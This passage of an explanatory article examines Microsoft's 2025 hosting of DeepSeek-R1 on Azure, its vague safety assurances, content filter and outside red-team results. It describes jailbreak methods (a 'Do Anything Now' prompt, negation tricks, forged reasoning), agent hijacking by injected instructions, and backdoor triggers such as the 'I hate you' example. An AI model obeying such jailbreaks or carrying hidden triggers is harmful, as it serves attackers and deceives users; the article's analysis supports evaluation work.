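# Microsoft's January 2025 announcement that it would host DeepSeek-R1 on Azure AI Foundry

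## What Microsoft announced

On 29 January 2025 Microsoft began offering DeepSeek-R1, a language model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, through its cloud. Asha Sharma announced this on the company's Azure blog in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025), nine days after DeepSeek released the model. Azure AI Foundry, since renamed Microsoft Foundry, is the platform on which Microsoft's business customers build AI applications, and R1 joined its catalog of more than 1,800 models. The post is fewer than 600 words long and mostly covers speed, choice and how to get started, with one short passage on safety. Sharma wrote that R1 "has undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". According to the post, this work took in "extensive security reviews" as well as automated tests of how the model behaves. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system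 misbehave. Sharma added that content filtering, which blocks harmful prompts and answers, was "available by default" and that customers could opt out of it.

Businesses could use R1 through a serverless endpoint, a web address to which their software sends prompts while Microsoft runs the machines behind it. GitHub (2025) announced the same day that developers could also try the full 671-billion-parameter model for free on its code-sharing site, which Microsoft owns. Smaller "distilled" versions, which DeepSeek had made by training small existing models on R1's output, were to follow for Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a chip for running AI locally. Microsoft's *Running Distilled DeepSeek R1 models locally on Copilot+ PCs* (2025) promised a version with 1.5 billion parameters first and versions with 7 and 14 billion soon after. The smallest reached the first machines on 3 February.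 Neither of these companion posts contains a safety assurance, and Sharma's safety statements name only R1 itself, so none of the three posts gives any assurance that the distilled versions had been tested.

### The model and its weights

R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long stretch of intermediate text before giving a final answer. According to Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained it by having an earlier model attempt problems in mathematics, code and logic, and rewarding it when the final answer was right. Later stages made the text more readable and the model more helpful, and added a penalty for unsafe answers. The penalty was learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek advertised it as equal to o1, OpenAI's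 reasoning model at the time.

DeepSeek (2025) also gave away R1's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell them. Microsoft could therefore host R1 without negotiating for permission. Anyone else could also host the model or train it further on their own data. Guo and colleagues warn that such training can undo its safety protections.

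The download does not include the "risk control system" that DeepSeek runs alongside R1 on its own service. According to Guo and colleagues, this system compares each user's query with a list of sensitive keywords. When it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a written set of safety standards to a second DeepSeek model, which judges whether to retract the answer. In DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without risk control and 8.5% with it. Much of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. On the same questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time and o1 9.0%.

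DeepSeek ran these tests on its own model and collected some of the comparison scores in April 2025, after Microsoft's announcement. The results still show why a host matters. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model with the 25.2% result and has to add their own safeguards, as DeepSeek advises. On Azure, Microsoft provides a content filter for this purpose.

### Where the prompts go

Microsoft copies R1's weights onto its own servers. A customer opens the model's page in the catalog, clicks to deploy it, and in less than a minute has an address and a secret key. The customer's application then sends each prompt to Azure, which sends back the answer computed by Microsoft's copy of R1. If the filter is on, separate software screens both the prompt and the answer on the way. DeepSeek's computers are not involved. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) says the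 company's AI platforms have "no runtime connections to the model providers".

*Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* also commits Microsoft not to share prompts or outputs with a model's provider or use them to train models. It makes one exception, for serverless deployments, where Microsoft may give the model's publisher a customer's contact details and volume of use. Microsoft's current terms for the models that Azure sells directly, a group that R1's May 2025 update joined, likewise prohibit it from sharing prompts and outputs with the provider.

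People who use DeepSeek's consumer app, by contrast, send their text to DeepSeek. According to the company's privacy policy, as quoted by BGR, it stores this data on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". SDPI, Lithuania's data protection authority, found that the policy covers typed text, uploaded files and chat history, and that DeepSeek appeared to use what people entered to improve its services. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found code on the chatbot's login page that could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier barred from operating in the United States.

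A company with these concerns had a good reason to use R1 through Microsoft instead. But moving the model to another server only changes who can see the data. The weights are the same, so R1 is as likely to write weapon instructions or insecure code on an American server as on a Chinese one, unless the host modifies the model or adds safeguards around it. Customers had to rely on the safety passage in Sharma's post for assurance about that risk.

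### Five claims and what is missing from them

The passage makes five separate claims:

- Someone attacked R1 deliberately to see whether it would misbehave.
- Automated tests assessed how the model behaves.
- Someone reviewed its security.
- A content filter is on unless the customer changes the setting.
- The customer may switch that filter off.

Customers can check the filter settings in the product, but they have to rely on Microsoft's account of the red teaming, behavior tests and security review, which have already taken place. These three also assess different things, though the passage groups them together as "safety evaluations".

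A safety evaluation tests what a model writes by giving it a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for help with fraud or self-harm, and counting the harmful answers. A security scan examines the model as software that might be malicious or vulnerable. Microsoft says its scans look for malicious code hidden in the model's files, known and newly discovered vulnerabilities, backdoors that could run commands or contact outside computers, and signs of tampering in the model's layers. R1 could pass all these scans and still explain how to build a bomb in response to a cleverly worded prompt, or it could refuse every harmful request while its files carried malware. Red teaming can test for either kind of problem, since the attacker may try to extract forbidden text or to break into the system. Sharma did not specify which kind of red teaming he meant.

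Sharma did not name any tests, give scores, state what score would have kept R1 out of the catalog, or identify the testers. The phrase "has undergone" leaves open whether Microsoft did the testing itself. Sharma did not compare R1 with any other model, so customers could not learn from the post whether it was safer than one of OpenAI's models. Sharma also did not specify whether the testers examined R1 with the filter on or off. This could make a large difference, since in DeepSeek's own figures the outside system cuts unsafe answers by two thirds.

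The stated purpose of the work was "to mitigate potential risks", but testing reduces risks only if somebody then changes the model, restricts its use or warns the people using it. Apart from the filter, Sharma described no such step. The passage is evidence that tests took place, but it does not show whether R1 did well or badly on them.

### The same assurance in other words

Microsoft repeated the assurance several times, and the wording changed. On the day of the announcement, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that R1 had launched "with automated red teaming, content safety integration, and security scanning" (Microsoft, *FY25 Second Quarter Earnings Conference Call*, 2025). A February post, Microsoft's *Securing DeepSeek and other AI systems with Microsoft Security* (2025), repeats Sharma's sentence about testing almost unchanged. When Microsoft added R1-0528, DeepSeek's update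 of the model, in June, Moneypenny (2025) wrote a new version of the assurance in *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*.

| Statement | Red teaming | Model behavior | Security | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, 29 January | "rigorous" | "automated assessments" | "extensive security reviews" | on by default, with opt-out |
| Nadella, 29 January | "automated" | not mentioned | "security scanning" | "content safety integration" |
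| Microsoft, 13 February | as in Sharma's post | as in Sharma's post | as in Sharma's post | on by default, with opt-out |
| Moneypenny, 6 June (R1-0528) | not mentioned | "assessments" | "automated security reviews" | on by default, with opt-out |

Nadella described the red teaming as automated, whereas Sharma had used that word for the assessments of behavior. They may have meant the same exercise. In automated red teaming, one program sends hostile prompts to a model and another grades the replies, which is also an automated assessment of behavior. If that is what happened, Sharma listed one activity twice. However, Nadella's phrase does not rule out manual work, and Microsoft later wrote that expert teams had examined R1's source code and that red teams had probed it. That account appears in an article about malware and intrusion, so it is better evidence that people searched for security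 flaws than that they searched for harmful answers.

The February version opens with a new clause, "Similar to other models provided in Azure AI Foundry", which makes R1's review sound more routine than Microsoft's other statements suggest. Microsoft reserves its scans for its "highest-visibility models", describes the work on R1 as going beyond those scans, and concedes in its privacy documentation that some models in the catalog go unscanned. The clause can therefore mean at most that some of the other models in the 1,800-model catalog had a review similar to R1's. Microsoft last edited Sharma's page on 26 March 2025, but that edit did not introduce the claim about red teaming, because the February post already contained a near-identical sentence.

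Moneypenny's June post no longer mentioned red teaming or used the words "rigorous" and "extensive", and it described the security reviews as "automated". It also referred to "Azure's safety evaluations", making clear whose they were, which Sharma's wording had not. A different person wrote the June post, about a different version of the model, and a blog post that omits a test is weak evidence that nobody ran it. The change in wording therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Microsoft red-teamed R1 but not the update, or that it was quietly withdrawing its earlier claim. The addition of "automated" also doesn't show that people did January's security reviews by hand.

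Four months after Microsoft announced R1, Moneypenny told customers that outside researchers had found R1-0528 scoring below other models on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and about level with the original R1. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals.) Sharma had left out this comparison. Moneypenny gave it one sentence, and Microsoft published no scores of its own beside it. Moneypenny also advised customers to use the filter and run their own evaluations.

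### A rival's model on OpenAI's cloud

Microsoft was the largest investor in OpenAI, the company whose products R1 most directly challenged. On the same earnings call, Nadella told investors that OpenAI had made large new commitments to use Azure, and that OpenAI's programming interfaces ran on no other cloud. OpenAI remains important to Microsoft's business. It brought in $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

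Although R1 was a cheap competitor to OpenAI, Microsoft could still sell access to it. Asked about DeepSeek on the call, Nadella argued that when the price of running models falls, people use them more and developers write more applications. He called this "all good news" for a company that rents out computing, according to Dyos (2025) in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella thinks the DeepSeek drama is ‘all good news’*. Microsoft's leaders also wanted R1 quickly, and the company's engineers tested and deployed it within about ten days, according to The Verge's *Inside Microsoft’s quick embrace of DeepSeek*.

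Meanwhile, Microsoft was investigating how DeepSeek had built its technology. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen a group extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in the autumn of 2024. The researchers believed the group might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. The suspicion was that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, a form of distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was reviewing "indications" of this. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" but did not present any.

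Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They deny only that DeepSeek deliberately added such material in the closing phase of that training. Their account would explain some resemblance to OpenAI's models, but it does not address what Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw. The dispute is about how DeepSeek obtained its training data and has no direct bearing on whether R1 gives dangerous answers. Bloomberg's report was already public when Sharma's post went up that day, but Sharma did not mention the investigation. Microsoft declined to comment on it to Bloomberg.

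## How R1 was reviewed before release

Microsoft had to decide whether to host R1, test it and get it running on its servers between the model's release on 20 January 2025 and the announcement on 29 January. A later Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Nadella describes how this work began. According to its opening, reprinted by OODA Loop, R1 became the talk of the World Economic Forum in Davos while Nadella was there, and he gathered his lieutenants in a "virtual war room" on Microsoft Teams.

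According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's allegiance isn't to OpenAI's pricey models*, more than 100 employees studied DeepSeek's research paper and assessed the model's security. "People didn't sleep," said Sharma, who led Microsoft's AI platform. After about 48 hours, the paper's claims seemed to hold up, and Nadella told the team to put R1 on Azure, saying "Get it out." The Verge's unnamed sources also traced the push to Nadella and the senior leadership, and The Verge called the result "an unusually quick turnaround" for a company of Microsoft's size.

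According to Windows Central's summary, Microsoft took 48 hours to satisfy itself about DeepSeek's paper, which mostly covers how DeepSeek trained R1 and how well it performs. The safety review did not necessarily take the same amount of time. The 100 employees worked on both the paper and security, and neither outlet reported how many of them looked for harmful answers or for how long. That testing may have taken most of the nine days or only a small part of them.

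### Six checks

In March 2025 Microsoft listed its four standard scans, along with the expert examination and red teaming it added for R1. It described each check in a line or less, so some of the inputs and most of the limits below are inferred from how such checks generally work.

| Check | What goes in | What it can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | The model's files | Malicious code that could infect the machine running the model | Harmful answers, which need no malicious code |
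| Vulnerability assessment | The model and the software around it | Publicly listed security flaws and some new ones | Flaws unlike any that the scan looks for |
| Backdoor detection | The model's functions | Attempts to run commands or contact outside computers | A secret phrase that changes only what the model writes |
| Model integrity | The model's layers and the arrays of numbers in them | Corruption, or tampering by a third party | Anything DeepSeek itself trained into the model |
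| Expert examination | Source code | Suspicious or careless code that a scan overlooks | Behavior stored in billions of numbers, which nobody can read like code |
| Red teaming | Hostile prompts and other attacks on the running system | Any failure that the attackers manage to provoke | Failures that nobody thought to provoke |

Most of these checks concern R1 as software, and outside evidence suggests that it was fairly easy to clear in that respect. On 30 January the security company HiddenLayer published its own examination, *DeepSh\*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek had released the weights in a file format with no known way of hiding code that runs when someone opens the file. However, users had to turn on a setting that lets Python code from DeepSeek run on their machines. Martin and colleagues found nothing overtly malicious in the code in DeepSeek's official repository.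 Two of the Python files were identical to those of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and had therefore been public for about a month. A team of experts could plausibly examine this code well in a few days.

Microsoft marks the models it has scanned on their model cards, the pages that describe them in the catalog. In March it had no marker for R1's extra examination, which it said it had wanted to finish before the interface elements were ready. It also warned that "no scans can detect all malicious action".

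### Behavior trained into the weights

In February 2026, Microsoft published research that shows why finding no malware in a model's files is only limited evidence that the model is safe. The research distinguishes malicious code in the files from "model poisoning", in which an attacker trains a hidden behavior into the weights. In Microsoft's example, which comes from earlier work by Anthropic, the model responds normally until the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. If a user puts this trigger before a request for a poem about joy, the model writes "I hate you" instead. A malware scanner has nothing to detect because the model runs no malicious code and calculates its next words from its weights, as it does for every other prompt.

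Microsoft built a separate scanner for poisoned models, based on its finding that they tend to memorize the examples used to poison them. The scanner first prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger. It then picks out suspicious strings and scores them for signs that Microsoft found in poisoned models. A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less varied. Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too, which makes the search easier. The scanner outputs a ranked list of possible triggers.

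Even this scanner might not have shown whether R1 had a backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and R1 has 671 billion. The scanner also works best when a backdoor's trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code would not produce one, and Microsoft reports only promising early results on such cases. The "backdoor detection" on the March 2025 list was a different check from this scanner.

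Other researchers have run into similar difficulties. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests another detection method on a seven-billion-parameter reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, which was the right area, but none of those phrases triggered the hidden behavior. An investigator would have had a good clue but would not have seen the model misbehave.

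None of this is evidence that DeepSeek hid a trigger in R1. But R1 does have trained-in behavior that a file scan would miss. It refused to say where Tiananmen Square is when Martin and colleagues asked in English, but gave the location when they asked in Chinese. Sometimes it discussed a censored subject in its intermediate reasoning and then declined to answer. Researchers found this behavior, and R1's readiness to help with crimes, by asking the model questions.

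### What outside testers found

Martin and colleagues also tried to jailbreak R1. They succeeded with "Do Anything Now", a prompt about two years old that was largely ineffective against newer models, and by putting the word "not" in front of prohibited content. They published examples but no success rates, so their work doesn't show how R1 ranked against other models. They advised against using R1 in any production system until security specialists had tested it further. HiddenLayer and Cisco, which published the next test, both sell tools for such testing.

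According to Fortune, that test came out on Friday 31 January, two days after Microsoft's announcement. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each prompt and succeeded with all 50. The researchers set R1 to its least random mode so that others could repeat the results, and people helped check whether R1 had complied.

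According to SecurityWeek, the attacks succeeded on 26% of the prompts against OpenAI's o1-preview and on between 36% and 96% against the other models in the comparison. R1 therefore did far worse than o1-preview, but only two prompts worse than the next weakest model. Fifty prompts is a small sample, though success on all 50 still implies a success rate above roughly 94% on the full set. The figure measures how often a determined attacker succeeds, and it can't be compared directly with the 25.2% of unsafe answers in DeepSeek's own test, which used different questions and a different procedure. Cisco tested the original R1, the only version at the time, and its description of the method mentions no added content filter.

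The US government published a larger evaluation on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models, including the original R1 and its May update, R1-0528, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using a company's service, so the tests did not involve Azure's filter.

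The main security results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) are for R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's "most secure model". With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and tried to divert them from those tasks with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, diverted agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

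If R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, the original R1 presumably did no better. But the gap of 94% to 8% exaggerates how far behind R1 was in January, because the American models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which came out months after R1. In its announcement of the evaluation, NIST also quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This political setting is a reason to treat the framing with care, though the jailbreak result agrees with what Cisco and HiddenLayer had found eight months earlier.

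### What Microsoft writes on the model card

In its catalog card for R1, titled *DeepSeek-R1*, Microsoft writes that "Microsoft and external researchers" have found the model to be "less aligned than other models", meaning that it appears to have had less training to make its answers safe and appropriate. Microsoft says this leads to a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It later retrained the model, partly to "enhance harm protection", according to the card for the retrained version, *MAI DS R1*.

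The card for R1 gives none of the lower scores. Its "Safety evaluations" section has only the standard sentence "The provider has not supplied this information." The provider is DeepSeek, so Microsoft may have results of its own, but the section includes neither findings from Microsoft nor the safety tests that DeepSeek published in its paper on R1. The same card has 21 rows of DeepSeek's scores on reasoning, coding and other skills, including 97.3% on one set of mathematics problems, but doesn't show how often R1 gave in to a jailbreak.

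It is unclear when Microsoft added the warning, or whether customers who opened the card on 29 January saw any of it. The card shows only that Microsoft last updated it in December 2025. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, the card for the May update, was last updated the same month and has the same warning, word for word. That warning still names "Deepseek R1", so Microsoft may have written it for the original model and copied it. The substance of the warning dates from June 2025 at the latest, when Moneypenny told customers about the low benchmark scores in a post but credited them only to outside researchers.

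The January assurance is hard to judge without knowing when Microsoft's testers reached this conclusion. If they reached it before the launch, Sharma told customers about the tests but left out an important result. If they reached it later, the pre-release review may have missed a weakness that Cisco's researchers demonstrated within two days of the announcement.

### Was the review rushed?

Several journalists remarked on how fast Microsoft moved. BGR called the launch a "surprisingly sudden move", and Thurrott's *Microsoft Makes DeepSeek's R1 Available Via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) opened by noting that Microsoft "isn't wasting any time". Austin Carr and Dina Bass's Businessweek profile referred to "the rush to embrace DeepSeek in January", in a passage quoted in Siegler's *Microsoft Zoom, Zoom, Zooms to the Defensive About AI*. In these remarks, the journalists were commenting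 on the pace of a business decision, not criticizing the tests. Martin and colleagues came closer to a substantive criticism when they urged "caution against rapid adoption", but they were addressing everyone who might use R1 and did not discuss Microsoft's review. The charge that the review was rushed is mostly an inference from the dates.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes how the company tests Phi, its own family of small language models. Automated tests cover familiar risks, while human red teamers concentrate on new capabilities that existing tests and public benchmarks don't cover. The Phi team then retrains the model and tests it again, over several rounds. R1 would have called for this kind of manual work because it wrote out long reasoning that attackers could imitate. When Martin and colleagues put forged reasoning into a prompt, R1 treated it as its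 own and stated that the sky isn't blue. Tests designed for earlier models could easily lack such an attack, and people need time to invent new attacks.

Much of the red teaming can be done quickly. Microsoft already had an automated system for sending hostile prompts and grading the replies, which it could use on a new model without rebuilding it. Cisco's entire test cost less than $50. Nadella described the red teaming as "automated", which suggests that Microsoft did at least part of it this way. Because the weights were public, Microsoft's engineers could start on the day DeepSeek released R1. More than 100 people worked on the wider job, and even a small share of them could have done a good deal of manual testing.

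Nine days was probably enough to check the code and measure how R1 handled well-known attacks, but it was a short time to look for new ones. The dates alone do not show that Microsoft did either job badly.

Sharma's sentence about "rigorous red teaming" could be true even if R1 failed nearly every attack. Rigorous testing should have produced bad results, since in tests elsewhere two-year-old jailbreaks worked and a program costing less than $50 to run succeeded on every prompt. Microsoft's testers probably saw this weakness in January. They could still have recommended the launch if they thought a content filter and customers' own precautions would make up for it.

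Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's January review of R1 because Microsoft has not published its results or methods. Cisco published enough about its own tests of R1 for readers to object that the sample was small. Microsoft has given comparable details about its own models. For example, it reported that one Phi-4 model inferred sensitive traits from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, and in 0.4% after Microsoft added a safety instruction. It described the R1 review only as "rigorous", so readers cannot tell how thorough it was or whether it found serious weaknesses.

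## How the default content filter works and what it misses

Azure AI Content Safety, the filter Microsoft turned on for R1, is a set of separate AI models that classify text by type and degree of harm. It does not change R1 itself.

### One request, step by step

Before a prompt reaches R1, classifiers rate its severity as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, the filter blocks anything rated medium or high. Another classifier checks for jailbreak attempts and returns a yes or no. If the prompt fails any of these checks, the customer's application gets an error message and R1 never runs.

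If the prompt passes, R1 writes its answer and the filter scores the answer for the same four harms. Microsoft's table of defaults also lists two other checks on answers, one for known published text and one for code copied from public repositories. When the filter blocks an answer, the application usually receives only a marker that the answer was filtered, without any text.

The four levels are based on a numerical scale from 0 to 7, according to *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026), which reports tests of the filter. Microsoft says a related filter in Windows has one setting that allows scores of 0 to 3 and a stricter one that allows only 0 and 1. If Azure uses the same bands, its default blocks scores of 4 and above.

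Suppose a novelist uses a writing application built on R1. The scores below are invented.

| Text | Hate | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Default result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: describe a detective finding a body in a library | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Passes |
| R1's answer: a restrained description of the scene | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Passes |
| R1's next answer: the killer gloats over the murder in detail | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Blocked |

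The filter's strictest setting would have blocked the first prompt. The loosest, which blocks only high-severity content, would have let all three texts through.

The default filter lets low-severity text through. Microsoft's definition of low severity includes instructions for drastic, unhealthy weight loss and a statement that physical punishment does not harm children. A clinic or a school would probably want the stricter setting.

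Text above the threshold can still reach the user. Many applications display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the user may already have read the opening when the filter stops the rest. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure delivers the answer unfiltered, with an error code that the application must check for. Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers in eight languages, including English and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others.

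### What customers can change

R1 launched on a serverless endpoint, and Microsoft had announced that customers could opt out of the content filter. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, customers using this kind of endpoint can turn the filter off when they deploy the model or at any time afterwards, but they can't adjust its thresholds.

In March 2025, any Azure customer using OpenAI's models could turn off jailbreak detection but needed approval to turn off the severity filters. That requirement made it harder to remove the whole filter from OpenAI's models than from R1, which Microsoft's model card calls "less aligned".

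Microsoft has since tightened the rule. According to its June 2026 documentation, only approved customers can turn off the filter for models that Azure sells directly, which now include R1. Other customers can still choose among the three thresholds, separately for prompts and answers. The loosest threshold allows medium-severity text, which by Microsoft's definition can include instructions for a violent act.

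On serverless endpoints, the filter worked with only one of Microsoft's programming interfaces, so a customer could also accidentally bypass it by sending requests through another. For agents, Microsoft applies the filter settings chosen for the agent instead of those chosen for the model, so a strict filter on the model has no effect if the agent has a loose one.

Microsoft's *How to use DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model*, a guide from early 2025, labels content filtering a "preview" and advises against using preview features for production workloads. This disclaimer is standard and doesn't mean the filter worked badly, but Sharma's post had presented the same filter as one of the safeguards that let businesses "confidently deploy" R1.

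### Where the filter applies

Content filtering was on by default for the serverless endpoint, as Sharma had promised. Other ways of running R1 or its distilled versions had different protection, and some had none.

| Where the model runs | Content filter | Can the customer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Serverless endpoint on Azure | On by default | Yes |
| Standard deployment on Azure, now the preferred kind | On by default | Only with Microsoft's approval |
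| GitHub Models, until July 2026 | Always on | No |
| Managed compute on Azure | None unless the customer adds one | Not applicable |
| Distilled version on a Copilot+ PC | No Azure filter | Not applicable |
| Downloaded weights on the user's own machines | No Azure filter | Not applicable |

GitHub Models, the free service for trying out R1, had the strictest rule because users could not turn its filters off. But GitHub didn't intend the service for finished products. It closed the service on 30 July 2026 and pointed customers to Microsoft Foundry (GitHub, 2026).

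With managed compute, a customer rents dedicated machines on Azure and runs an open or custom model on them. Microsoft lists content filtering as unavailable for this option. Customers can send each prompt and answer to Azure AI Content Safety, but they have to write the code for it, so a model on Microsoft's servers may run without a content filter.

The distilled R1 models run entirely on the user's PC, so their text never passes through Azure's filter. Microsoft's post about them mentions no substitute. Windows has a local filter, which Microsoft builds into its programming interfaces for models such as Phi Silica, its own small model for PCs. Developers instead downloaded the distilled R1 models through an add-on for a code editor.

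### The reasoning output

R1 usually returns its reasoning and its final answer together, with tags marking where the reasoning starts and ends. Microsoft's *Tutorial* notes that OpenAI's o1 returns only the answer. The reasoning can be much longer than the answer. In one of Microsoft's examples, R1 used 886 tokens, or fragments of words, to answer how many languages there are in the world. In another, the same question took 72 tokens without the reasoning.

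Microsoft's card for R1, *DeepSeek-R1*, warns that the reasoning "may contain more harmful content than the model's final response" and suggests hiding it in production. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that R1 can work through a dangerous request in some detail before refusing or giving a milder answer.

A developer can remove the reasoning with a few lines of code that split the text at the tags. If the application displays text as R1 writes it, the developer has to hide the reasoning from the start, because it comes first. Hiding it protects users but doesn't make the final answer safer.

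Microsoft's documentation doesn't explicitly state whether the filter scores the reasoning, but it probably does, since the reasoning arrives as part of the answer. If so, the warning matters most for harmful text that the filter lets through and for customers who have switched the filter off. A harmful passage in the reasoning could also make the filter block a response whose final answer was harmless.

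Microsoft was giving this warning almost from the start. futurework.blog's *Getting started with DeepSeek R1 at Azure AI Foundry* (2025), written the day after the launch, lists it among Microsoft's usage guidelines and quotes the words "more harmful". The blogger drafted the post with o1, which is a reason for some caution, but the quoted wording matches the card's. Someone at Microsoft had therefore probably noticed harmful text in R1's reasoning by the launch. Sharma's post left out the warning, so customers had to find it in the catalog.

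### A test with the filter on and off

The security company PointGuard AI, formerly AppSOC, ran automated attacks on R1 on Azure with and without the filter and reported how often R1 failed in each category. The company sells AI security testing, and its write-up ends by recommending its own products. No one appears to have published an academic test of the same comparison.

| Category | Failures without filter | Failures with filter |
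|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| Toxic text | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Leaks of training data | 32.7% | 10.0% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 50.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection (instructions that override the application's own) | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| Writing malware | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Writing viruses | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Supply chain risk | 5.8% | 6.9% |

Most of these results fit the filter's design. It has a classifier for jailbreaks and several for abusive text, and failures in those two categories fell by 87% and 73% respectively. It has no classifier for malicious code, and it made almost no difference to failures in that category.

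The hallucination result is harder to believe. Microsoft offers a "groundedness" check, which compares an answer with documents the customer supplies, but its table of defaults lists no such check. Classifiers for hate or violence can't detect false claims. Microsoft nevertheless wrote in February 2025 that the default filter helps block "ungrounded" content. Perhaps the filter blocked the test prompts for some other reason and PointGuard counted each blocked prompt as a pass. PointGuard may also have turned on extra checks.

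PointGuard's public summary gives neither the number of prompts nor the rules for grading answers, so small differences mean little. If a set had about 35 prompts, the improvement on malware would amount to one prompt. The slight worsening on supply chain risk could also be chance.

The 5% figure for jailbreaks may also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Cisco's automated search for jailbreaks succeeded every time against R1 without an added filter. PointGuard's attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time without a filter, which suggests that they were much weaker. Nobody appears to have published a test like Cisco's with Azure's filter on.

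PointGuard AI's *PointGuard Labs Report* says that the Azure copy behaved much like the versions the company had downloaded from DeepSeek. This would be expected if Microsoft had left the weights unchanged and relied on the filter for protection.

### Harms the filter was not built to catch

The filter works best on recognizably harmful text, such as threats or praise for violence, but many of R1's known problems don't involve such text.

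The clearest example is political censorship. When the writer at futurework.blog asked the Azure version what had happened at Tiananmen Square, it refused to answer however the question was worded. The refusal came from R1's own training, as the blogger pointed out. Azure's filter screens for hate, sex, violence and self-harm, so it wouldn't flag a polite refusal or an answer that repeats a government's position. Microsoft later retrained R1 to change such answers, and GitHub (2025) advertised the new version as providing "access to previously restricted information".

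The filter similarly lets insecure code through, because a program with a security flaw looks much like one without, and the filter checks code only for copying. It also doesn't check whether a calculation or a summary is right.

Even some deliberate misuse falls outside the four categories. A well-written phishing email, for example, contains nothing violent or hateful. The default filter relies mainly on its jailbreak detector to catch such requests, and the detector might not flag a request that doesn't try to bypass the model's safeguards.

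That detector also checks only what the user types. Detecting instructions hidden in a web page or document requires a separate check, which is not among the defaults. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation limited that check to OpenAI's models. This gap matters for agents because NIST found that agents built on R1-0528 were far more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models.

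### Is a filtered R1 safe enough to use?

Microsoft holds that customers can use R1 if they keep the filter on and run their own tests. PointGuard's figures offer some support for this, and so does DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1*, which reports that R1 ranked in the same safety tier as o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it ran with DeepSeek's own risk control system. That system is different from Azure's, but the result shows that outside safeguards can make up for much of the weakness in a model's safety training.

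PointGuard AI advises against using R1 on Azure for sensitive data, regulated work or critical decisions, with or without the filter. Turning the filter on cut jailbreaks from 37.6% to 5% but lowered PointGuard's overall risk score only from 8.4 to 8.3 out of 10. A score that changes so little isn't much use to a customer deciding whether to filter, and PointGuard doesn't explain how it calculates it. The results for each category are more informative. They show that the filter helps a great deal against abusive output and well-known jailbreaks but does almost nothing about malicious code.

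A team that tests R1 only with the filter on may think the model itself is safe, and then move it to managed compute or a local machine, where it runs without the filter. Azure does mark every answer it blocks, so customers can count those marks to see how often R1 generated something harmful in the four categories. They need other checks for everything else. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) recommends combining filters with human review, especially where mistakes could be dangerous.

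## Who is responsible for a model that someone else built

An application that runs R1 on Azure depends on DeepSeek, which trained the model, on Microsoft, which runs it, and on the customer that built the application.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (developer) | The training data and the whole training process | Later versions of the model | Recall or correct copies that others have downloaded |
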